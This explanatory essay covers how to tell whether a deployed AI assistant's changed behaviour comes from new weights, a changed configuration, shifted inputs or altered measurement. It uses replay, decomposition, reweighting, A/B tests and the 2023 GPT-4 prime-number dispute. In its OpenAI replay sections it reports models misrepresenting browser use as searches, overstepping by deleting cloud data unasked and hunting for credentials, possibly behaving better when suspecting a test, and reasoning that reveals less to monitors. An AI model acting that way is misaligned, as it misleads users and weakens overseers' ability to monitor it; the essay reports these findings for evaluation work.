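# Telling apart a changed AI system from a changed environment

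## What can change when an AI system starts to behave differently?

Most people use AI as a hosted service, meaning that a company runs a large language model on its own machines and people reach it through a website or an app. A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. Other companies' programs use the model through an endpoint, an address at which the provider serves a named model for a fee. A shop's support assistant is typically somebody else's model plus the shop's own instructions, documents and tools.

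When an AI assistant's answers become shorter or less accurate after release, or it starts declining things it used to do, users tend to conclude that somebody changed the model. They are sometimes right, but the same symptom can come from a new line in the instructions, a new document in a database, a different group of users, or a new way of counting results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, gives two reasons why tests before release cannot establish how a system will behave: the same input can lead to different outputs, and real use brings inputs that no controlled test contains. The report also describes a practical obstacle: developers, hosts and providers each hold only part of the information about a running system.

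### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support assistant about a late parcel. Roughly the following steps happen before an answer appears, though their order varies between products.

The name on the screen does not always show which model answers a message. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, that depends on the user's plan, the workspace's settings, how far a rollout has progressed and the user's usage so far. A subscriber on the $200 plan who reaches the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro gets GPT-5.6 Thinking from then on. The menu entry "Latest" is an alias, a name that the provider may point to newer versions over time.

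The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message, can also change. One sentence there can affect every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions the May 2025 edit after which xAI's chatbot Grok raised an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

The assistant may then need facts, which it gets through its harness, the program around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and settings. The harness searches a retrieval index (a searchable store of documents) for passages about deliveries and adds them to the prompt. It may also call a tool, such as a lookup in the order database. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally bases its advice on the customer's order history. When the lookup service limits the number of requests, the agent cannot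 get the history and gives generic advice instead. To the customer, the assistant seems to have got worse, although its model and instructions have not changed.

All this text passes through the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. They yield a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling step picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. The serving stack, the hardware and software that do this work, can also affect behaviour. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the inference engine, caching, hardware and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision) among those that can alter an endpoint's behaviour while it still passes the usual checks of speed and availability. Answers also vary from run to run when nobody has changed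 anything.

Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out. They are often smaller AI models, called classifiers, that look for forbidden content. A request to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model that sets off a classifier usually goes to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including search results, files and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger the switch. If a developer has turned on automatic fallback, later turns of the same conversation may also go straight to the substitute model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

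A filter can change independently of the model. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier that screens biology questions, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Someone who chose "Fable 5" both times and asked about a lab result before and after the retraining could easily have got answers from two different models. Users see a notice when a fallback happens. Another Fable 5 safeguard, which covers requests for help with building AI models, worked invisibly until critics objected, as Fortune (2026) reported.

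### Four groups of causes

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists much the same layers and notes that providers update each one on its own schedule, often without changing the public name. To find the cause of a change, we can sort the layers and what surrounds them into four groups: the weights, the rest of the configuration, the environment and the measurement.

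The configuration is everything that answers one request: weights, serving stack, harness, filters and settings. The weights are grouped separately because they are much harder to inspect. An engineer can read an edited prompt and see what differs, but nobody can do that with billions of altered numbers, so people learn what a change of weights did mostly by testing the changed model.

The environment consists of the users' requests, tool results, retrieved documents and web pages that reach the configuration from outside. The mix of requests can change with the season, a news story or a new group of customers. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) uses the term "natural prompt distribution shift" for one such change, in which the prompts that arrive after release differ measurably from those used to train the model to follow instructions.

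People forget that the measurement can change too. It includes the test questions, the grader, the sample of conversations that somebody reads, and the rule for what counts as a failure. For example, according to Anthropic's developer guide, when a classifier declines a request, the program that sent it receives a normal, successful response with one field that marks it as a refusal and often no text. A monitor that counts errors will detect none of these refusals, one that searches answers for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss many of them, and one that reads the field will detect them all. A team that switches from one method to another will see its refusal rate jump even though the assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

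Tests by outsiders have the same weakness. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers of Fable 5 had some prompts refused or sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and could not readily tell which model was answering. A score from such a test partly measures the filter. For agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps, even the input is hard to determine. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider each contribute some of what the agent reads, so reconstructing the full input can take considerable work.

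### Where the system ends

The line between system and environment is partly a choice. The shop built the retrieval index and can restore last week's copy, so it has good reason to count the index as part of the system. The company that developed the model can count the same index as part of the environment, because its contents reach the model as text in a prompt, much like what the customer typed.

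Researchers disagree on this too. Ristea and Mavroudis count retrieval and tools as part of the configuration. Ezell and colleagues class tools, and the information that comes through them, as "contextual factors", along with the user's task. They concede that the boundary is unclear, and advise putting each factor in whichever category best helps to find a fix. That seems sensible, provided that the investigator fixes the categories before comparing two dates and doesn't change them afterward. By default, an operator could count the harness, including its tools and search software, as part of the system, and the information they return as part of the environment. An operator that writes and versions all its own documents might reasonably count those as part of the system too.

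### Inputs, outputs and the failure rate

A little notation makes the groups easier to handle. Write x for an input and y for an output. The system gives output y for input x with probability p(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x". Inputs arrive with probability p(x), which describes the mix of requests. Let f(x, y) equal 1 if the measurement counts y as a failure for input x, and 0 otherwise. The failure rate R that a monitor reports is then

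R = Σ p(x) · p(y|x) · f(x, y), summed over all inputs x and outputs y.

New weights or a new configuration change p(y|x), the probability that the system produces output y given input x. A changed environment alters p(x), the distribution of inputs, and a changed measurement alters f, the function that scores the outputs. The overall result, R, is a single number that depends on all three, so a rise in R does not show which of them changed.

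The choice of boundary determines what x contains. For the shop, x is the customer's message and anything else that comes in from outside, so editing the system prompt changes p(y|x). For the model's developer, x is all the text that arrives at the endpoint, including the system prompt, so the same edit changes p(x). Both descriptions are correct, which may be why a provider and its customer can both be telling the truth when the provider says the model has not changed and the customer says the assistant has.

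An older machine learning term for a change in p(x) alone is "covariate shift". The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, and gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) formally defines the same idea as "pure covariate drift". Both works use y for the correct label, which is a fact about the world, while here y is the system's output, right or wrong. "Input shift" is therefore the safer term for a change in the mix of inputs when the system itself is unchanged.

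With human users, p(x) and p(y|x) often don't change independently, although the formula can also suggest otherwise. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example, with invented numbers, of two models that draft emails, each serving 100 people. Both models produce a usable draft for 90% of routine emails. For difficult ones, the older model succeeds 30% of the time and the newer one 70%. The newer model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and an excellent draft encourages its user to try something difficult next. So in the second round the older model gets 80 routine requests and 10 difficult ones, while the newer model gets 10 and 80. Over both rounds, the older model succeeds about 87% of the time and the newer one 81%, although the newer one is at least as good at each kind of task. Someone watching only the success rate would report that the update had made things worse.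 The mechanism looks plausible for any assistant whose users learn what to ask of it.

### A support assistant whose refusals double

Suppose the shop's assistant refuses 4% of requests one week and 8% the next. The shop's engineers could reasonably suspect any of these:

- The provider pointed the alias at newer weights, which decline more often.
- The provider tightened a filter. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists more refusals of previously supported requests among the effects of provider updates behind an unchanged endpoint.
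- A colleague added a sentence to the system prompt about not giving legal advice, and the model applies it to refund questions.
- The order database is rejecting lookups at busy hours, and the assistant tells customers that it cannot help.
- Someone uploaded a memo to the retrieval index that says staff must not discuss a product recall.
- The recall brought in a wave of compensation claims, which the assistant has always refused more often than other requests.
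- The analytics team installed a new refusal counter.

A rise in compensation claims alone can double the assistant's overall refusal rate. If the assistant has always refused 2% of ordinary questions and 22% of compensation claims, and claims make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. If claims grow to three tenths, the rate becomes 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 22% = 8%, with every p(y|x) unchanged. Several causes may also occur together. A recall could plausibly lead to the memo, the claims and the overloaded database in the same week.

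### Detection and attribution

Showing that the refusal rate really rose doesn't explain why it rose. Climate science has long separated these two tasks, calling them detection and attribution. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate panel, defines detection as demonstrating a change in some statistical sense without giving a reason for it, and attribution as establishing the most likely causes with a stated level of confidence.

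For the shop, detection is the easy part. With 5,000 independent requests a week and a true refusal rate of 4%, chance alone would typically move the weekly count about 14 away from the expected 200. A count of 400 is far outside that range. This calculation assumes that weeks are otherwise alike. The IPCC insists that both detection and attribution require knowledge of a system's ordinary variability, so the engineers would want some months of past rates. They are also looking at this week because it stood out, and the IPCC warns that a question prompted by a striking observation is hard to test on that same observation.

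A fixed list of requests can also reveal changes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions of a system choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. A value above zero means that some requests need review, though the update may have been an improvement. The measure misses cases where both versions answer but only the earlier answer is right. It also would not identify the cause of a change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) argues more generally that finite benchmarks reveal symptoms of a behavioural change but not its root causes.

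An operator can test what caused a change in ways a climatologist cannot. The IPCC notes that unequivocal attribution would require controlled experiments with the climate, which nobody can run. The operator can restore last week's system prompt and see what happens. But the operator cannot restore last week's weights if the provider has withdrawn them, and an outside researcher can restore even less. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, when a published result about a hosted model fails to replicate, the researcher cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the method differed, or the system changed under the same name.

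Safety monitoring has to identify the cause of a change because each cause needs a different response. If new weights made a model more willing to help with something dangerous, the provider can roll them back. Safety tests of the old weights provide little evidence about the new ones, so the new weights need the same tests. If a prompt is at fault, the operator corrects it and repeats the tests that ran with it, while tests of the bare model still hold. If a document was poisoned, the data source needs to be restricted. If only the users changed, the old results still hold for the requests they covered, but the tests need to include the new ones. A faulty counter needs repair, and rolling back a sound model because of it could bring back problems that the update had fixed. Participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor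 had found an anomaly.

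## How can the effect of a changed system be separated from the effect of changed inputs?

Suppose the shop updates its assistant in the same month that it starts selling vitamins and first-aid kits. The assistant's monthly failure rate then rises from 1.4% of requests to 3.45%. Customers now ask many more health questions, which the assistant has always handled worse than others. The two rates can't show how much of the rise came from the update, because the old and new systems answered different sets of requests.

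The shop needs to know how often the old system would have failed on the new requests, and how often the new system would have failed on the old ones. It can estimate both by replay, which means running recorded inputs through another version of the system. "System" here means the whole configuration, not just the weights.

### Crossing two systems with two sets of inputs

Suppose the old system fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 5% of health questions, and the new system fails on 1.5% and 8%. Health questions grow from 10% to 30% of traffic. The old system would then fail on 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2% of the new mix, and the new system would fail on 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 8% = 2.15% of the old mix.

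| | Old mix (90% ordinary, 10% health) | New mix (70% ordinary, 30% health) |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1.4% (observed) | 2.2% (replay) |
| New system | 2.15% (replay) | 3.45% (observed) |

If only the mix of questions had changed, the failure rate would have risen from 1.4% to 2.2%, an input effect of 0.8 percentage points. If only the system had changed, it would have risen to 2.15%, a system effect of 0.75 points. These add up to 1.55 points, but the actual rise is 2.05. The remaining 0.5 points come from the interaction between the two changes. The update raised the failure rate by 3 points on health questions and by 0.5 points on ordinary ones, so it caused more failures once health questions became more common.

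The same split works for any number of question types. Write r(x) for the probability that a system fails on input x, which is Σ p(y|x) · f(x, y) over all outputs y. The failure rate is then R = Σ p(x) · r(x). Let Δp be the change in an input's share of the traffic and Δr the change in the probability of failing on it. Multiplying out (p_old + Δp)(r_old + Δr), summing over all inputs and subtracting the old failure rate leaves

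R_new − R_old = Σ Δp · r_old + Σ p_old · Δr + Σ Δp · Δr.

The three sums are the input effect, the system effect and the interaction. For the shop, the interaction is (−0.2 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 3) = 0.5 points.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, devised this kind of decomposition in 1955. Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder brought it into economics in 1973, where Oaxaca used it to study the wage gap between men and women. Two groups can earn different wages because their members differ in schooling and experience, or because employers pay them differently for the same schooling and experience. The shop's problem has the same form, with requests in place of workers.

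Filling in either of the two missing cells is enough to split the change into two parts. If the shop can run only the new system, it can replay the old requests, get 2.15%, and attribute 0.75 points to the system and 1.3 to the inputs. If it can run only the old system on the new requests, it will attribute 0.8 points to the inputs and 1.25 to the system. Both splits add up to 2.05 points, so two teams could report quite different system effects and both be correct. Anyone who reports a system effect should therefore name the mix of requests it refers to. This also applies to fixed tests, since the measured damage from this update would be 3 points on a test made up entirely of health questions and half a point on a test without any.

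The difference of 1.25 percentage points is the useful number for deciding whether to roll back, because the shop has to serve the customers it has now. For them, the old system would lower the failure rate from 3.45% to 2.2%.

All of these figures carry sampling error. Suppose the shop grades 2,000 independently sampled answers for each cell. The standard error of the system effect on the new mix is then

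√(0.0345 × 0.9655 / 2000 + 0.022 × 0.978 / 2000) ≈ 0.0052,

or about 0.52 points. The 95% interval around 1.25 runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.3 points, which is fair evidence that the update did harm but a poor measure of how much. The interaction is worse off, because it depends on all four cells. Its standard error is about 0.67 points, more than the interaction itself, and the shop would have to grade over 14,000 answers per cell before half a point amounted to two standard errors.

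Replay can improve on this if both systems answer the same sampled requests, because an unusually hard sample is then hard for both. In the best case, where the new system fails on every request the old one fails on, plus some others, the standard error of the system effect falls to about 0.25 points.

### Dividing the interaction, and adding more causes

People often want one number per cause, with the numbers adding up to the total. Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game. It provides these numbers by averaging each cause's effect over the possible orders of the changes. If the inputs change first, they account for 0.8 points and the system for 1.25. If the system changes first, it accounts for 0.75 and the inputs for 1.3. The averages are 1.05 points for the inputs and 1.0 for the system.

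In effect, each cause gets half of the interaction. This equal split is a convention, because the extra half point needed both changes and would disappear if either were reversed. With only two causes, it is probably better to report the interaction separately and let readers decide whether to divide it.

With more causes, a separate term for every possible combination soon becomes unreadable, and averaging is more attractive. For n causes, the share of cause i is

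φ(i) = the average, over all n! orders, of R(S with i) − R(S),

where S is the set of causes already switched from old to new when the turn of cause i comes, and R(S) is the failure rate in that state. Computing it exactly requires the failure rate for every combination, and there are 2ⁿ of those. The seven suspects behind the shop's doubled refusal rate would need 128 cells, many of which nobody could fill by experiment.

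Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the missing cells from data. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In the shop's case, the customer's question might influence the retrieved document, and both might influence the answer. Each variable has a "mechanism", its probability distribution given the variables that directly influence it. Any change in the answers must then come from a change in one or more mechanisms, such as how the search software picks a document for a given question. The method replaces old mechanisms with new ones in the model. The impact of each replacement depends on which other mechanisms have already changed, so the method uses Shapley values to divide the total change among them.

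*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same idea to a drop in a model's performance. It combines Shapley values with importance weighting, which reweights old data to stand in for new data. The mechanisms' shares add up to the total change, and a mechanism gets a share of zero if it did not change, or if its change made no difference to performance in any combination. These properties are sensible for an investigation in which most of the candidate mechanisms will turn out not to have contributed to the drop.

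The results depend on the graph, though. *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026), which describes the same method, assumes the graph is correct. If the shop's engineers forget that a promotion affects both who writes in and how busy the order database is, the shares will still add up, but some will be wrong. The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the causes. Counting the weights and the system prompt as two causes instead of one can change the inputs' share, even though the traffic is the same.

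### Reweighting when the old system is gone

Often the shop can't run the old system at all, because the provider has withdrawn the old weights. It may still have last month's requests, answers and grades. From these it can estimate how the old system would have done on the new mix, by giving each old request the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

Ordinary questions get a weight of 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 and health questions 0.3/0.1 = 3. The weighted failure rate is 0.9 × 0.78 × 1% + 0.1 × 3 × 5%, which again comes to 2.2%.

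Reweighting the old requests makes the estimate less precise. Only about 200 of the 2,000 old requests concern health, but they now count for 30% of the estimate. The standard error of the 2.2% is about 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.33 if the shop could replay 2,000 new requests through the old system.

Reweighting is valid under covariate shift but not under concept shift, in which the right answer to an input changes. Suppose the shop cuts its returns period from 30 days to 14, but the assistant keeps telling customers it is 30. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, but those answers are now wrong. The new policy requires a change to f, the formula's rule for what counts as a failure.

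Concept shift can easily be mistaken for a system effect. If the shop reuses last month's grades for the old system but grades the new system by today's policy, every "30 days" answer from the new system will look like an error caused by the update. Grading all four cells by the same policy prevents this. Regrading the old answers by the new policy then shows how much of the rise comes from the changed facts alone.

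Reweighting fails altogether where old and new inputs do not overlap. If the shop starts selling sleep aids, customers may ask whether they can take them with prescription medicines. Nobody asked that before, so p_old(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. Broad categories can hide the problem. Questions about sunscreen and drug interactions may both be labeled "health", in which case the calculation gives old sunscreen questions a weight of 3 and returns 2.2%. That figure doesn't measure how the old system would have handled drug interactions. Replay avoids this problem if the old system can still run.

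In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) take a fixed prediction model that does worse on new data than on its training data and split the drop into three parts: more of the hard examples that were already common in training, a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes, and poor performance on examples that were rare or absent in training. They tried this on employment predictions from census data and on satellite images, where it helped explain why some methods of adapting a model to new data had brought no improvement. If the third part were large, a monitoring team could not settle the question from old records and would have to collect and grade new cases.

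### OpenAI's replayed conversations

OpenAI has used replay on a large scale to forecast how a new model will behave. Its researchers described the approach in December 2025 as "production evaluations", and in June 2026 Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published a longer study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It drew on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next response, and used another model to grade that response for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. After the newer model's release, they graded its live traffic in the same way and compared the rates of misbehavior.

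The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate of a category of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test of deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be predicted as 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2 did about as well overall. But replay had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a safety team most needs to know about.

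The largest replay error involved "calculator hacking", a habit first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 responses in live traffic. GPT-5.4 did it 1.7 times per 100,000 when replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations, but 35.2 times per 100,000 after release. An investigator who relied on the replay would have wrongly concluded that the new model had almost dropped the habit.

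To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues ran a comparison much like the shop's. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the inputs were the same as in live use, so any gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from the replay itself. They then isolated the effect of the changed inputs by comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rates on its own conversations with its replayed rates on GPT-5.2's. Most of the large errors came from the replay. If the replay had reproduced live conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling pipeline and the one serving real users, which they have since fixed.

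The shop can easily do a similar check. Before it trusts the 2.15% for the new system on the old mix, it can replay the old requests through the old system, if that still runs, and see whether the result is close to 1.4%. If it is not, the replay differs from live service in some way that affects the result, perhaps a missing tool or a different temperature setting.

OpenAI's next published comparison, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), used replays for both models. GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol each answered conversations from GPT-5.5's traffic, to "remove the role of confounders". Two categories showed a statistically significant change. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and bad responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. The significance threshold was a lenient 0.1, with no correction for testing several categories, so up to one comparison in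 ten could pass it by chance. Replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations gave a median error of 1.2. Comparing two replays cancels only flaws that affect both models alike, but it is still much safer than comparing a replay with live traffic.

A replay before release can only use the old mix of inputs, because the new mix does not exist yet, and better engineering won't change that. In the shop's table, a replay would measure the system effect of 0.75 points, not the 1.25 points that customers later experience. OpenAI acknowledges that a more capable model, a new tool or a world event can change what people ask, and recommends using the most recent traffic available. The main study also left out business customers, users who had opted out of having their data used to improve models, and conversations with file attachments. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs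 less than once in 200,000 messages.

Outsiders have no access to such traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They used five recent OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Although the conversations were old, the estimates were a rough guide to live rates. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private traffic. But in the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, they found errors about 37 times larger than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so the collection has little in common with long sessions of tool use. Reweighting could not have solved this overlap problem.

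Williams and colleagues also measured how much the rates varied while the same model stayed in service. This variation was typically larger than the difference between successive models, although the biggest changes did tend to come with a new model. OpenAI edited system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, so changed inputs can't explain all of this variation. Still, a simple before-and-after comparison of live rates would often attribute a change to the new model when it was no larger than the normal variation under the previous one.

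### Where replay breaks down

A recorded conversation contains one user's reactions to one system. Suppose a customer tells the old assistant that a parcel is late, the assistant asks for the order number, and the customer types it. If the new assistant explained the delivery policy instead, the customer's recorded reply, a bare order number, would make no sense.

OpenAI's method avoids this by keeping the old model's messages in place and replacing only the last response. Every response then fits its conversation, but the new model is continuing its predecessor's conversation. If the new model is worse at asking for the order number, the replay won't show it, because the old model has already asked. Nor will it show whether the new model would slowly talk a user into a bad idea over 20 messages. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated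 several turns, which is reassuring for ordinary chat, but they call that experiment preliminary.

Agents make the problem much harder. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on what the agent did before. If the new agent renames a file at step 3 that the old agent left alone, the recorded result of step 4 may no longer match the folder. If the new agent had a 99% chance of matching the old one at each step, only about 37% of its runs would still match the recording after 100 steps. Letting the new agent use live tools would solve this, but it could then cause the kind of harm the test is meant to predict, such as leaking data or breaking something.

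OpenAI addresses this by having another language model simulate the tool results. In a test with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, a judge model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. The original session helps less when the new model takes a very different path, as the researchers point out, and those are the cases in which the system has changed most.

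OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each wrote a new final turn for the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, with simulated tools. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehavior, meaning actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Astra also had fewer less serious flags, on 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol, though it searched for credentials more often.

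The replay may not have treated both models equally. In 9.6% of tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. If models behave better when they suspect a test, this difference favors Astra. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

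The measurement may also have changed along with the model. The monitor judged misbehavior by reading the models' written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehavior. That seems less likely for drastic actions, which are often recognizable from the tool calls alone, than for deception or overclaiming. Astra probably did behave better on these tasks, but the 53% reduction is not a reliable measure of how much better.

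### Assigning live traffic at random

Alternatively, the shop can run both versions with real customers, giving each customer one version at random. This is called an A/B test. Seasons, news stories, database failures and policy changes then affect both groups at the same time. The groups start with the same mix of requests apart from chance differences, so the shop doesn't need to reweight them. Customers respond to the version they are actually using, and the tools return real results.

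AI developers also use A/B tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less often than GPT-5.1. The figure comes from monitors that read the model's reasoning in large samples of pre-release A/B-test traffic.

Assigning whole customers to one version is usually better than assigning single requests. A customer whose messages alternate between two versions gets a confusing conversation and never has time to learn what either version can do. However, requests from one customer tend to resemble each other, so 2,000 requests from 200 customers provide less information than 2,000 requests from 2,000 customers. The two versions must also not affect each other's performance. If the new assistant makes twice as many lookups and slows the order database for everyone, the old one will start to fail as well,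 and the comparison will understate the damage.

A live test also exposes real people to a version that may be worse. That risk is tolerable if the system is a slightly clumsy support assistant, but not if it might help build a weapon. A cautious developer would replay first, then move a small share of the traffic to the new version. Once the old version is gone, investigators can no longer use random assignment to explain a change that has already happened, but they can still reweight if they have good logs. A probe set run alongside live traffic can also help if it was already running before the change.

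Random assignment measures every effect of giving people the new version, including changes in what they choose to ask. In Li's invented example of two email-drafting models, users bring the better model harder requests, so in the second round it succeeds on only 72% of its requests, while the older model succeeds on 83% of its own. An A/B test would show a real drop of 11 points in the success rate.

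Comparing both models on both mixes of requests explains why the success rate fell from 83% with the older model to 72% with the newer one. The newer model is better on both mixes. It would have succeeded on 88% of the older model's requests, while the older model would have succeeded on only 37% of the newer model's requests. Here the changed system caused the change in inputs, so an operator who runs an A/B test should still record what each group asked.

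## Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023, or did the tests mislead?

Comparing two versions of a system on the same requests only works if investigators count failures the same way both times and the count measures what they care about. The best-known dispute over this concerns GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Many users complained that spring that it had become worse, and a study published in July seemed to prove them right. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Some news reports then declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

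The most quoted result was about prime numbers. GPT-4 recognized them 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% of the time in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's percentages refer to a list of 500 numbers, though Fortune (2023) described them as the share of times it got one number, 17077, right.

The researchers sent every question through OpenAI's endpoint, left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1, which makes answers vary little. Both versions got identical questions, so a change in the inputs can't explain the differences, which must come from the system or the measurement.

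### A test made up entirely of primes

All 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%, and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, therefore tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. They left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of these numbers prime as well, and the June version called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default answer had changed.

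Chen and colleagues revised their paper in August. They added 500 composites, drawn at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Both pairs of figures can be right, because accuracy on a mixed test is an average:

accuracy = s · (accuracy on primes) + (1 − s) · (accuracy on composites),

where s is the share of primes. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got 70.4% of the composites right to reach 84.0% overall. The same calculation for June gives 2.4% and 99.8%. From these we can work out what other mixes would have shown.

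| Share of primes in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first version of the paper) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (revised version) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73% | 89% |
| 0% (random composites only) | 70.4% | 99.8% |

Only about 11% of the whole numbers in that range are prime. If the researchers had picked numbers at random, the June version would have beaten the March version by about 16 percentage points, and the headlines could have been about a big improvement. The two versions would have tied if about 24% of the numbers tested had been prime.

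The choice of composites also affects the score. About 67% of the composites in the range are even or end in 5, and only about 5% are as hard as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. A rule that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly the March version's score. The score alone can't show whether GPT-4 worked this way.

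The two teams interpret the same answer differently. When asked whether 19997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139, stated that none of them divides the number, and concluded that it is prime. Chen and colleagues present this as correct reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never did any of the divisions, though they admit that the line between carrying out the procedure and pretending to is unclear. Chen and colleagues also found a mistake that supports this objection. The March version wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 leaves a remainder, when the result is exactly 1441.

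### What did change

The prompt told the model to think step by step, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting, but the June version had stopped showing its work. GPT-4's answers to the prime questions averaged 638 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this.

A second math task is better evidence on whether the steps mattered. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked how many happy numbers were in each of 500 short intervals, with and without the instruction to reason in steps.

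| GPT-4's accuracy at counting happy numbers | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| With the instruction | 83.6% | 35.2% |

The June version nearly always answered 0 or 1, so defaulting to those answers earns roughly a third of the marks here. The March version could not have reached 83.6% that way, so its steps must have helped. Without the instruction, the two versions did about equally badly, and the large gap appears only where the March version wrote out its reasoning and the June version didn't.

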